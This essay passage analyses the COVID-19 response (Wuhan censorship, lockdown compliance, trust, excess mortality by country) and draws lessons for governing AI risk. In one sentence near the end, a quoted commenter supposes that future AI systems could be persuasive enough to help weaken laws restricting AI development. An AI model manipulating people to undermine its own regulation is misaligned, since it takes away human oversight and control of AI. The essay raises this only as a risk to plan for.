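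These figures measure the effect of delay, not of censorship specifically. Lai and colleagues' model does not include doctors, newspapers or censors. It moves the whole package of travel bans, case-finding and distancing to an earlier date, so the result would be the same if honest confusion had caused the delay. To attribute the 95% to censorship, someone would have to show that China would have begun all these measures three weeks sooner with free speech. On 2 January, three weeks before the Wuhan lockdown, officials knew of a few dozen cases and no deaths. It is hard to believe that any government would have sealed off a city on that evidence.

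The six days from 14 to 20 January are a better test, because the leadership already expected a pandemic and chose not to tell the public. The one-week figure is the closest match but is probably too high even for that period. Officials were already privately distributing test kits and ordering hospitals to screen patients, so a public warning would have added only some of the measures included in that figure.

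The benefit to other countries is even more doubtful. More honesty in early January would have given their governments more time, but many might have wasted it, as they wasted February. A smaller outbreak in Wuhan, with fewer infected travellers leaving the city, would have been a more certain gain.

### Orders from Beijing or fear in Wuhan?

One explanation is that Beijing was slow because local officials withheld information from it. Hubei province was holding its two most important political meetings of the year in Wuhan that January, and officials there did not want an epidemic to disrupt them. Hospital staff had to clear reports with their supervisors before sending them higher. The sudden change after the Thai case supports this explanation. China's official inquiry into Li's treatment went no higher than the local police. It called their letter "improper" and advised the city to have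 it revoked.

But the national authorities knew much of this. A team from Beijing reached Wuhan on 31 December and quickly learned of the laboratory results, according to The Independent. The order to laboratories and the directive about SARS both came from national bodies. Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist in Shenzhen, hundreds of miles from Wuhan, said he told the CDC at every level, including Beijing, that he had found six infected members of one family on 12 January. The CDC's internal figures did not include them. The leadership itself chose to stay silent after 14 January.

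The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Local fear explains much of the missing case data, while national policy explains the withheld genome and the final six days. National policy also caused much of the local fear. Wuhan's mayor said in late January that he could disclose information only with authorisation, and Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, argues that growing repression under Xi had made officials more reluctant to pass on bad news. In a detailed 2024 book on the outbreak, the political scientist Dali Yang blames a combination of political structure, bureaucratic procedure and errors of judgement (Ran's review, *Wuhan*). Peaple (2024), who interviewed Yang, also points to groupthink among the experts.

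Once its leaders had decided to act, China moved fast. It sealed off Wuhan three days after Xi's statement. The average time between a patient's first symptoms and a confirmed test fell from 12 days early in the outbreak to 3 days in early February. Lai and colleagues estimate that without the control measures there would have been 67 times as many cases by the end of February. A system that punishes people for acting without permission can respond very quickly once its leaders give permission, but they have to be convinced first.

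Some experts defend the wait. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that health officials who raise the alarm too early lose credibility and may be ignored the next time. This is a fair argument for taking a few days to check the evidence, but a poor one for telling the public that the risk is low while privately preparing for a pandemic.

### Information control in democracies

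Democratic governments also restrained people with bad news. On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US CDC, warned reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and could severely disrupt daily life. Share prices fell and President Trump was angry. Within days the White House required health officials to clear public statements with the vice-president's office. In Seattle, the infectious-disease researcher Helen Chu had a large collection of swabs from a flu study, but officials would not let her test them for the coronavirus because her laboratory lacked the right certification. Her team tested some anyway and found a local teenager who had caught the virus without travelling, but officials then told her to stop testing.

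The early advice on masks was a different kind of failure. At the end of February the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, saying that masks would not protect them but that health workers needed them. These claims seemed to contradict each other. The US CDC reversed its advice on 3 April. Officials had a good reason to save masks for hospitals, but people who noticed the contradiction had less reason to believe later announcements.

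Private companies also controlled information. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made. A natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory, and the policy discouraged discussion of that possibility too. Facebook dropped the policy as President Biden ordered a new intelligence review of the virus's origin, and in January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* argues that silencing dissenting experts can cause useful evidence to be overlooked and make the public more suspicious. It is rather generous to dissenters, many of whom were wrong, but its point holds for questions that the evidence has not settled. *Corona pan(dem)ic* also counts 18 governments that, by July 2020, had used the spread of false claims about the virus as an excuse to silence critics.

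All of this was milder than censorship in China. Newspapers reported Messonnier's warning the next day, and she was not forced to sign a confession. But the response still did not come early, which suggests that open information is necessary for an early response but far from sufficient.

### Who could silence a warning about AI?

For AI, the information would start inside a company. Its staff see what a new model can do months before anyone else, and the company has commercial reasons to keep the results private. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements. A month later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to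 warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. A government that treated advanced AI as a military secret could impose much harsher penalties than a company can.

California has partly addressed the letter's complaint. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act bars developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, even if no one has broken a law, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage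 these risks. Li Wenliang was an eye doctor who told his friends, and the act would not protect his equivalent at an AI company, who would neither work on these risks nor have gone to the authorities.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers workers in any role, contractors and former staff, and it protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger. But it only protects people who report a breach of the law, so it doesn't cover warnings about dangers that are legal, which is the problem the letter described.

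China has the shortest deadlines. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report significant cybersecurity incidents within an hour and most other network operators within four. They generally report to the Cyberspace Administration, which told news sites in January 2020 not to mention SARS. The rules cover AI services only as part of computer networks in general. China has no dedicated law protecting AI workers who warn the public, but it did learn something from Li's case. Its revised infectious disease law, in force since September 2025, protects people from liability if they report a suspected outbreak that turns out to be a false alarm.

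In one respect, a warning about AI would be easier to suppress than the warnings from Wuhan. Chinese censors could not suppress all the evidence of the virus because it infected people outside their control. After a traveller fell ill in Thailand, scientists there sequenced part of the genome themselves, and Beijing could no longer hide the danger. A dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model may leave no evidence outside the company's computers until the model does harm. Any earlier warning would have to come from outside inspectors or from employees protected against retaliation.

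Openness about AI can also be risky. Publishing the coronavirus genome helped laboratories make tests and vaccines, but publishing exactly how a model breaks into computer systems, or how its developers built it, could help other people break into systems or build a similar model. Some secrecy about AI is therefore sensible, which gives companies and governments a respectable reason to keep quiet about things they would rather not admit. China's health commission also had a respectable reason when it cited biosafety on 3 January. Regulators can partly reduce this problem by requiring confidential reports, as California does, but the public then has to trust the officials who read them to act.

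## Did people follow the rules?

In early March 2020, behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough for it to work, according to *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*. They thought other European countries were locking down "more for solidarity reasons". Britain then locked down too, and compliance was "higher than expected".

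These doubts may have led to deaths by delaying action. Anna Petherick, a public policy researcher at Oxford, led a large study of how people's behaviour changed during 2020. *Flagging vs rising adherence*, her team's paper on it, notes that some governments that were slow to respond, including the UK's, had publicly questioned whether citizens would keep to the rules. Britain had other reasons for delay. The UK inquiry found, according to BBC News, that the government's scientists did not know how widely the virus was spreading by 12 March. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containment.

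### The forecasts that failed

The June 2020 essay collects predictions that had turned out too gloomy. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned governments not to expect much from copying "a few surface features" of China's policy. Two months later, countries from New Zealand to Germany had driven the virus down after copying only some of China's measures. Tara Kirk Sell, an American health-security researcher, said on a podcast that she had had little faith in stay-at-home orders and was surprised they were possible in the United States. Government modellers expected London to run out of intensive-care beds, but it did not.

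The most extreme forecast on the list came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who on 1 March put the eventual death toll at 190 to 760 million. A comment in the discussion *What will be the big picture implications of the coronavirus* shows how someone could arrive at such numbers. Epidemiologists expected about half the world, or roughly 3.8 billion people, to catch the virus. If 10–20% of them needed hospital care, there would be 380 to 760 million patients, and most would probably die because the hospitals would be full.

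Much of this error had nothing to do with how people behaved. As the essay acknowledges, early data greatly exaggerated how many patients would need a hospital, and even with hospitals overwhelmed, the virus would have killed only about 2% of the people it infected. Correcting the fatality rate alone lowers the forecast to about 76 million deaths, assuming half the world still caught the virus. WHO later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal period) in 2020 and 2021. The public's reaction and the vaccines therefore have to account for a much smaller gap than the original forecast suggests.

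The forecast of infections also looks better now than it did in June 2020. By the end of 2022, most people in England and the United States had caught the virus, many of them after vaccination. The pessimists didn't foresee that people would slow the virus for long enough to get vaccines first.

The list is one-sided because its author was looking for pessimists who had been wrong. Forecasts from Metaculus and the "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, were consistently below 10 million deaths, which was too low by WHO's estimate. The essay also quotes a blog post that correctly predicted that any modern population would accept "draconian measures" before it let its hospitals collapse, but the same post predicted that COVID would probably never become a full-fledged pandemic.

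The failed predictions about lockdowns are better evidence, because whether governments would order them and whether people would stay at home did not depend on anyone's estimate of the hospitalisation rate. Many informed people expected too little of both governments and the public.

### A late but strong reaction

The essay names this pattern the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to", after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel. People react to danger late but strongly. The reaction is dependable, but it involves little planning and fades when the danger no longer seems near. The essay attributes the difference between Germany and the United States to planning, and argues that even badly governed countries avoided the worst because of this reaction.

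Stefan Schubert had described the corresponding forecasting mistake four years earlier in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), arguing that people are too ready to assume that others will sleepwalk into disaster. Marx, for example, did not expect the ruling classes to do enough to avoid a revolution. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how millions of people will try to stop it. Many predictions are also really warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

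Schubert claimed only that forecasts of disaster tend to be too gloomy, not that people always avoid disasters. He also recognized that anyone who relaxes because of his argument makes disaster more likely. In a comment on the 2020 essay, he quoted an economist friend who had predicted on 9 March that most rich countries would have few deaths, "but only due to drastic measures". Countries did take drastic measures, but a great many people still died.

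### Why R stayed near 1

In the spring of 2020, R in the United States stayed close to 1, though there was no obvious reason for it to settle there.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that people's behavior might be part of a control system that corrects itself like a thermostat. People get scared and stay home when cases rise, then go out again when cases fall. The essay adopts this explanation and treats this pattern as a consequence of the late, strong reaction.

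A small example shows why such a system leads to 1. Suppose R is 3 when nobody takes precautions, and people reduce their contacts as the number of deaths a day, D, goes up:

R = 3 ÷ (1 + D/100)

Suppose that at 100 deaths a day, people have half their usual contacts and R is 1.5. Suppose also that each round of infection multiplies daily deaths by R, starting from 10 a day.

| Round | Deaths a day | Contacts, as a share of normal | R |
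|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 91% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 27 | 79% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 61% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 117 | 46% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 162 | 38% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 186 | 35% | 1.05 |
| 7 | 195 | 34% | 1.02 |

Deaths rise when they are below 200 a day, because R is above 1, and fall when they are above 200, because R is below 1. The epidemic therefore settles at 200 deaths a day with R at 1, although nobody was aiming for either number. A less cautious population also ends up with R at 1, but with more deaths. If people halve their contacts only when deaths reach 200 a day, the epidemic settles at 400. An R near 1 therefore suggests that people are reacting to the epidemic, but doesn't show how well.

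Real people react late, because deaths come weeks after infections. If the people in the example respond to the previous round's deaths, the number overshoots to about 330 a day, drops to about 150 and climbs again. Something similar happened in the United States. Five weeks after an earlier update, according to the essay, R there had swung around 1 and was reaching it for the third time.

The essay adds that government measures work on top of this reaction, so a few extra precautions could "make all the difference". In the example, they help less than this suggests. If the government removes a fifth of all contacts, R drops below 1 for a while and deaths fall from 200 a day to 140, but people relax as deaths fall and R goes back to 1. That reduction is well worth having, but to keep R below 1 for good, the measures must remove more than two thirds of contacts even after people have stopped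 being afraid.

### Fear or the law?

If people were mainly reacting to danger, they should have stayed at home even where no law required it. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tested this in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, using mobile-phone data on customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses. They compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, did not. Comparing visits before and after an order could not separate the effect of fear from the effect of the order, because a bad outbreak both frightens customers and prompts the order.

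Customer visits fell by about 60% from the start of March to mid-April, and the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that. Visits started falling before most of the orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more COVID deaths. The busiest shops lost the largest share of their customers. When some places repealed their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. Goolsbee and Syverson's *Research Update* found that the orders had similar effects later, 7.7% in the summer of 2020 and 8.9% the following winter.

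The control-system explanation predicts this link with local deaths. But the study counted only trips to businesses, so it missed parties and visits to grandparents, and it isolated only the effect of stay-at-home orders. Iowa, for example, never had such an order but did close its bars and restaurant dining rooms. One state's order may also have frightened people in neighboring states. And the American orders were mild by European standards, so the law may have mattered more in Spain or Italy, where police fined people who were out without a permitted reason.

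"Compliance" is a slightly misleading word, at least for the United States. The British advisers had asked whether people would obey an order to stay at home, but most of the Americans who stayed away from shops would have done so without one.

### How long did it last?

British officials also worried about "behavioural fatigue". If a lockdown began too early, people might tire of the restrictions and stop following them just when the country needed them. Many behavioural scientists objected that nobody had good evidence for this.

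Petherick's team used surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries and phone-location data from 124 countries to study how well people followed the rules, from each country's first compulsory closures until late 2020. They adjusted for how strict the rules were at each point, so that people did not count as careless for visiting shops that the government had reopened.

Distancing weakened over time. Five to six months after the first rules, the extra time people spent at home had shrunk by 44%, and the reduction in visits to shops and leisure venues had shrunk by 46%. In the autumn people became a little more careful again. Distancing declined among men and women, young and old, and in every region of the world. The decline was steeper in rich countries than in poor ones, although people in the poorest countries had cut their outings less to begin with. Mask-wearing rose steadily, perhaps because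 masks are cheap and people get used to them.

The officials were therefore partly right, although the researchers could not separate the effects of tiredness from those of lost income, weaker policing or a fading sense of danger. But fatigue was a poor reason to wait in March 2020. Distancing was strongest in the first month and took about five months to reach its low point, so a delay of a week or two could do very little to reduce later fatigue, and cases were growing several-fold each week. Fatigue matters more for a danger that requires restraint for years.

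Surveys of compliance call for caution because people are reporting their own behaviour. Few like to admit breaking a rule meant to save lives, and those who break it may be less willing to answer questions about it. People's standards also drift, so someone who saw nobody in April may feel very careful in August for seeing only six friends. In the 14 countries, people rated their own distancing at an average of 4.24 out of 5 in the first month, and by the low point that score had dropped by only 15%, compared with a drop of about 45% in the phone data.

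The gap between those two percentages reflects more than misreporting, because they measure different things. Relative to the normal variation in each measure, the declines were about the same size, at 0.76 standard deviations in the surveys and 0.65 to 0.70 in the phone data. Surveys seem to be a fair guide to whether people are becoming more or less careful, but not to how careful they are. Phone data is also limited, since it doesn't show whether people wore masks or kept their distance.

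### Trust and party

On 22 May 2020 two newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's senior aide, had broken the lockdown rules. He had travelled 420 km to a family estate with his child and his wife, who was thought to have COVID. Other senior figures had broken the rules, but they had apologised and resigned.

*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) could measure the public's reaction because its survey was already running. Between 24 April and 11 June, the survey collected 220,755 responses from 40,597 people, who rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. People in England rated the UK government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their own governments and so served as a comparison.

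Confidence in the government fell in England from 22 May onwards, and fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement. There was no similar fall in Scotland or Wales. People also did not lose confidence in the health service or the food supply, so general pessimism does not explain the fall.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. People were already following the guidelines less closely before the story broke, and over the next three weeks the gap between England and both Scotland and Wales grew. But the government had announced on 10 May that England would begin to reopen, while Scotland and Wales kept their lockdowns, and this difference could also have widened the gap. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020), which collects scientists' comments for journalists, pointed out that trust was already lower in England and thought the journey might have been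 a "last straw".

The UK inquiry was more confident. Its chair, Hallett, found that rule-breaking by ministers and officials "significantly increased the risk" that the public would not comply, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. That is plausible, but she was judging a risk, and nobody has measured how many people broke the rules because ministers and officials had.

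COVID provides mixed evidence for the usual view, set out in *Does Government Trust Matter?*, that people who trust their government comply more. An early review, *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, found 12 papers on trust and the pandemic, of which only three had been published. *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* notes that early studies linked trust to compliance, but that mistrust sometimes went with compliance too. This may be because people who trust a calm government see little reason to worry. In the first study in *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19*, trust in politicians had no overall effect on distancing. People who trusted other people in general distanced slightly less, but only if they had little trust in politicians.

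Petherick's team compared trust and movement in 50 countries. Distancing lasted longer where people trusted one another, but not where they trusted their institutions. After six to seven months, visits to shops and leisure venues had rebounded by 15.5 percentage points more in countries where people had low trust in one another than in countries where they had high trust. However, the high-trust countries had been less cautious at the start, so by then they had mostly just caught up with the caution of the low-trust ones.

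In the United States, people's behaviour also depended on their politics. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues, 2020) used location data from 15 million phones a day. It found that counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less between March and May 2020 than those that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap grew over those months and remained under stay-at-home orders. Party predicted distancing better than the number of local cases did, which suggests that people weren't responding only to the danger around them.

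### Were people only protecting themselves?

A commenter on the essay raises a serious objection. Staying at home helped to stop the epidemic, but it was also the best way to avoid catching the virus. The commenter, who had been planning to sit out the epidemic in an apartment, thought forecasters had failed to see that everyone else would do the same a little later. That would also explain why most governments did nothing in January and February. If the commenter is right, societies cannot rely on the same reaction to dangers where the sensible choice for each person is not the right one for everyone.

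The American phone data support this objection. Customers avoided crowded shops and were most careful where people nearby were dying, which is how people would behave if they cared only about their own health.

But self-interest doesn't explain everything. COVID was more than a hundred times as deadly for a 65-year-old as for a 25-year-old, so purely selfish young people would have carried on almost as normal. Yet in the 14-country surveys, people over 60 scored their initial distancing only 0.33 points higher on the five-point scale than people aged 30 and under. People with illnesses that made COVID more dangerous scored theirs only 0.16 points higher than people without such illnesses.

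Some young people surely overestimated their own risk, obeyed because they had to, or gave flattering answers. But such a small difference suggests that many of them stayed at home for someone else's sake. The results on trust between strangers also support this, because people have more reason to give up company for the common good if they expect others to do the same.

The objection is still a good one for AI. Staying at home in March 2020 made a person safer even if others went out, but a company that stops developing AI on its own loses customers to its rivals and may barely reduce the danger, even to its own staff. In a comment on the essay, Schubert listed this kind of free-riding among the conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster, with climate change as an example. He also listed dangers that arrive too fast, that people cannot clearly see coming, that voters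 find less pressing than everyday concerns, or that are technically harder to deal with than they first seemed.

A government can get round part of this problem by restraining every company at once, and it has a selfish reason to do so. In a pre-pandemic interview quoted in the essay, the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a United States that cared only about its own 300 million people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save three million of them on average. If the government values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to assess safety rules, that is worth $30 trillion. But governments also had a strong selfish reason to spend a few billion dollars preparing for a pandemic, and they mostly didn't. A government also can't pass laws for rival countries.

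### When a late reaction is too late

The essay does not claim that a late reaction is always enough, and its own example is how fast a virus spreads. A lockdown that lowers R from 3 to 0.7 removes 77% of risky contacts. If R had started between 1.5 and 2, the same lockdown would have pushed it below 0.5 and shrunk the epidemic quickly, despite the weeks wasted in February. If R had started at 8, it would have stayed near 1.9, and cases would have kept multiplying under a full lockdown. Countries that react at the last moment rely on the danger growing slowly enough, which they don't control.

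People may also react less strongly to unfamiliar dangers. They remember earlier plagues, at least through stories, and disgust makes them avoid the sick without thinking, but they have no such instinct about software.

People also need to agree on how bad things currently are. The essay predicted that countries with high social trust would do better for this reason, but the partisan split in the US shows that people can see the same daily death count and still behave differently. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a post looking back on the whole pandemic, predicts that misinformation and party politics will dominate discussion of AI as soon as it matters in elections. It predicts a middling response and argues that people who worry about AI are probably too pessimistic. One reader replied that a middling response is no comfort if humanity still dies.

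*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* imagines an AI crisis that follows the course of the pandemic. Over a couple of years the warning signs get slightly worse every day. Safety researchers raise the alarm and most people ignore them, nobody learns much from a few smaller disasters, and officials say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments restrict AI development either just before the crisis or just too late to help.

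A later commenter doubts that such a ban would do any good, because by then developers might need only 10 to 100 times more computing power to reach superintelligence. Researchers could still close that gap by finding better algorithms, so a ban might delay superintelligence by a few years at most. The commenter also expects AI systems to be persuasive enough by then to help weaken the laws. Lockdowns did not have this problem, because the virus still needed human contact to spread.

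Another commenter thinks that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever policies respectable sources have already proposed. If so, it is worth working out restrictions on AI in advance, even while nobody in power is interested, so that governments do not have to improvise them as Britain improvised its lockdown.

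## Why did countries respond so differently?

From 2020 to 2022, New Zealand had fewer deaths than normal, while Bulgaria had about one extra death for every hundred people. People who hope governments will handle AI sensibly can cite New Zealand as proof that a good response is possible, but the example supports their hope only if other governments could have done the same. It therefore matters whether the successful countries made better choices or just started in a better position.

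### Counting the dead

Reported COVID deaths are a poor basis for comparing countries. A country that tests few people, or rarely records causes of death, will report few COVID deaths however many it has. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reports that the actual death toll in countries with weak testing was commonly 50 to 100 times the reported one.

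Excess mortality mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recorded causes of death. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for 34 countries, nearly all of them rich. The paper projected each country's 2015–2019 trend in weekly deaths forward, separately by sex and age group, and compared the projection with the deaths that occurred. The measure includes people who died because a full hospital could not treat their heart attack, and it falls when distancing prevents deaths from flu.

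Excess mortality is an estimate. Many poorer countries don't register all their deaths, so researchers have to model even the total number of deaths. The expected number also gets less reliable every year, since nobody knows whether the 2015–2019 trend would have continued until 2024.

### Seven countries

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It then quarantined arrivals, used their phones to check that they stayed at home, and made its own masks. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, judge that Taiwan did not need a lockdown in 2020 or 2021. In late February 2020, South Korea had the largest known outbreak outside China, but it also avoided a national lockdown and controlled the outbreak with mass testing and by tracing contacts through phone and bank-card records.

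New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March and locked down on the 25th, before its first death. By June it had eliminated the virus, and it then made arrivals spend 14 days in supervised quarantine. China kept up its "Zero COVID" policy of mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns until December 2022. Sweden kept its primary schools, shops and restaurants open and relied mostly on advice. The United Kingdom and most American states locked down only after the virus was already widespread.

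Chen and colleagues' figures cover four of these countries (for the UK, the table gives England and Wales). The others are there for comparison.

| Country | Excess deaths per 100,000 people, 2020–2022 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −21 | −35 |
| Denmark | 26 | −21 |
| Norway | 82 | 152 |
| Sweden | 131 | 169 |
| Finland | 167 | 259 |
| England and Wales | 268 | 366 |
| United States | 405 | 431 |
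| Czechia | 514 | 578 |
| Bulgaria | 1,070 | 1,127 |

If the United States had merely matched England and Wales up to the end of 2022, about 450,000 fewer Americans would have died.

### How the end date changes the ranking

From 2020 to 2022, Sweden, Norway and Denmark had similar excess mortality, and Finland's was twice as high, according to *The aftermath of COVID-19*. Sweden had looked like a failure in the summer of 2020 because by the end of June it had reported about five times as many COVID deaths per person as Denmark and more than ten times as many as Norway. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* puts Sweden's excess for 2020 at 75 deaths per 100,000 people. Deaths in the other three countries began to rise in mid-2021, and in 2022 their excess per 100,000 was 52 in Denmark, 88 in Norway and 130 in Finland.

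In March 2023, a report that Sweden had the lowest excess mortality in the European Union and the Nordic region attracted international attention. Lindström (2024), in *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*, tested the claim by comparing Sweden with Norway, and counted 11,897 excess deaths in Sweden and 6,089 in Norway. Sweden has nearly twice as many people, so both rates are a little over 110 per 100,000. But the deaths came at very different times. A person who died in 2022 instead of 2020 had lived two more years and had been able to get a vaccine.

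China's record changed even more abruptly. By September 2021, about one person in a thousand there had caught the virus, compared with 433 in a thousand worldwide, according to *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022). The government dropped Zero COVID in early December 2022, and the virus spread through most of the population within weeks. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 1.87 million more people than normal died in the next two months. That is the highest of the four national estimates collected in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, and the lowest is 0.71 million.

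Those estimates come to between 50 and 130 deaths per 100,000 people in a country of 1.4 billion. Even the highest is about the same as Sweden's three-year total and a third of the American total. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates from web searches about mourning and funerals that about 1.48 million fewer people than normal died under Zero COVID, and that deaths were still 767,000 below normal after including the surge when the policy ended. The method is crude, but Zero COVID very probably saved more people than died when it ended.

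Many of the deaths in the surge still look avoidable. China's government was very good at stopping the virus, but it had no good plan for reopening, despite having nearly three years to prepare. It relied on Chinese vaccines, which protected the very old poorly. Even before the Omicron variant arrived, two doses of one of these vaccines were only about 55% effective at preventing death in people over 80.

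Taiwan had a milder version of the same problem. *The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience* reports that Taiwan had the lowest COVID death rate of any country until about July 2021. Deaths rose sharply from May 2022, and by the end of that year its total was the highest of the zero-COVID countries in the comparison. South Korea's largest wave also came in 2022, after it vaccinated most of its people.

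A later end date might also make the countries that did worst look better than they should. If the virus mostly killed people who were about to die anyway, deaths would drop below normal afterwards and cancel out part of the excess. Chen and colleagues looked for such a drop in 2023 and 2024 and found a statistically significant one in only three of the 34 countries: Greece, Latvia and Poland.

### The preparedness index

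In October 2019, two months before the first known case, the new Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second and New Zealand 35th.

Early studies found more COVID deaths in countries rated as better prepared on the Global Health Security Index, but this result depended heavily on the date. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared the scores with COVID death rates in the main EU countries and the UK. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths.

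Well-prepared countries tend to be rich, so they have more old people, who are far more likely to die of COVID-19. They also record deaths more completely, as Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*.

The 2023 study by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues tried to correct for both problems. It took estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. For each country, the researchers calculated how many people would have died if COVID had killed each age group at the American rate. They then divided the actual excess by that number:

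comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US death rate × number of people)

Suppose the American rate is 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 14 per 1,000 people over 65. At those rates, a country of a million people, a tenth of them over 65, would have 900 + 1,400 = 2,300 expected deaths. A younger country of the same size, with only 3% over 65, would have 970 + 420 = 1,390. If each has 1,390 excess deaths, their crude death rates are identical, but the older country's ratio is 0.6 and the younger one's is 1.

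Before this adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After it, the correlation was −0.39. Among countries with similar incomes, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. Ledesma and colleagues concluded that preparation saves lives.

This result is fragile, because the relationship disappeared when the researchers repeated the calculation with excess-death estimates from WHO and *The Economist*. They fairly criticise those estimates for relying more heavily on reported deaths. But IHME's figures look doubtful too, even for a country with excellent records. *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden* quotes IHME's estimate of 94 excess deaths per 100,000 in Denmark by the end of 2021, while Chen and colleagues found only 26 by the end of 2022. According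 to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers also work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) suggests a simpler explanation. Across the 59 countries studied, higher scores on the index went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship mostly faded when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and had fewer excess deaths, so combining the two groups produces a correlation even if scores and deaths are unrelated within each group. The index may therefore mainly reflect which countries are rich and well run.

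The United States did much worse than its first place in the index suggested. Its age-adjusted ratio was the 41st best among the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study. They blame states acting independently, early rules that delayed testing, and confusing public messages. The index could measure whether a country had laboratories and written plans, but not whether a president would use them.

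### Trust, SARS, islands and state capacity

Bollyky and colleagues considered a wider range of explanations, using data from 177 countries up to September 2021. They first adjusted infection and fatality rates for factors such as age, altitude, season and income, then tested preparedness scores, health spending, hospital beds, democracy, inequality, corruption and trust one at a time.

The preparedness scores again did not explain the differences between countries. Countries where more people trusted their government had fewer infections, and the link was stronger for trust in other people. If these links are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. Trust did not predict the share of infected people who died.

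This conditional result is stronger than the mixed evidence on trust and individual compliance would suggest. The condition matters a lot because countries with little trust between people also tend to have more corruption and inequality, so trust may partly stand in for those. Trust also cannot explain why Sweden did so much worse than Norway in 2020, because both are among the most trusting countries in the world. Even with both kinds of trust included, about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

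Previous experience of SARS is a popular explanation for East Asia's success, but it fits some countries better than others. It fits Taiwan well, which had hundreds of SARS cases in 2003 and built much of its quarantine system afterwards. South Korea had hardly any SARS, but it learned similar lessons from a hospital outbreak of MERS in 2015. New Zealand and Australia, however, did well despite having had almost no SARS. Canada was the only country in the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) with more than 100 SARS cases, yet its excess mortality during COVID was close to Sweden's. China had the most SARS cases, and its officials still suppressed the first warnings about COVID.

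Being an island helped. In Boyd and colleagues' data on 193 countries, islands had 65 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 in 2020 and 2021, compared with 194 in other countries. Islands that kept their borders closed for longer had fewer deaths, but elsewhere the length of closure made no visible difference. South Korea is nearly an island for this purpose, since its only land border is with North Korea. The United Kingdom did badly even though it is an island.

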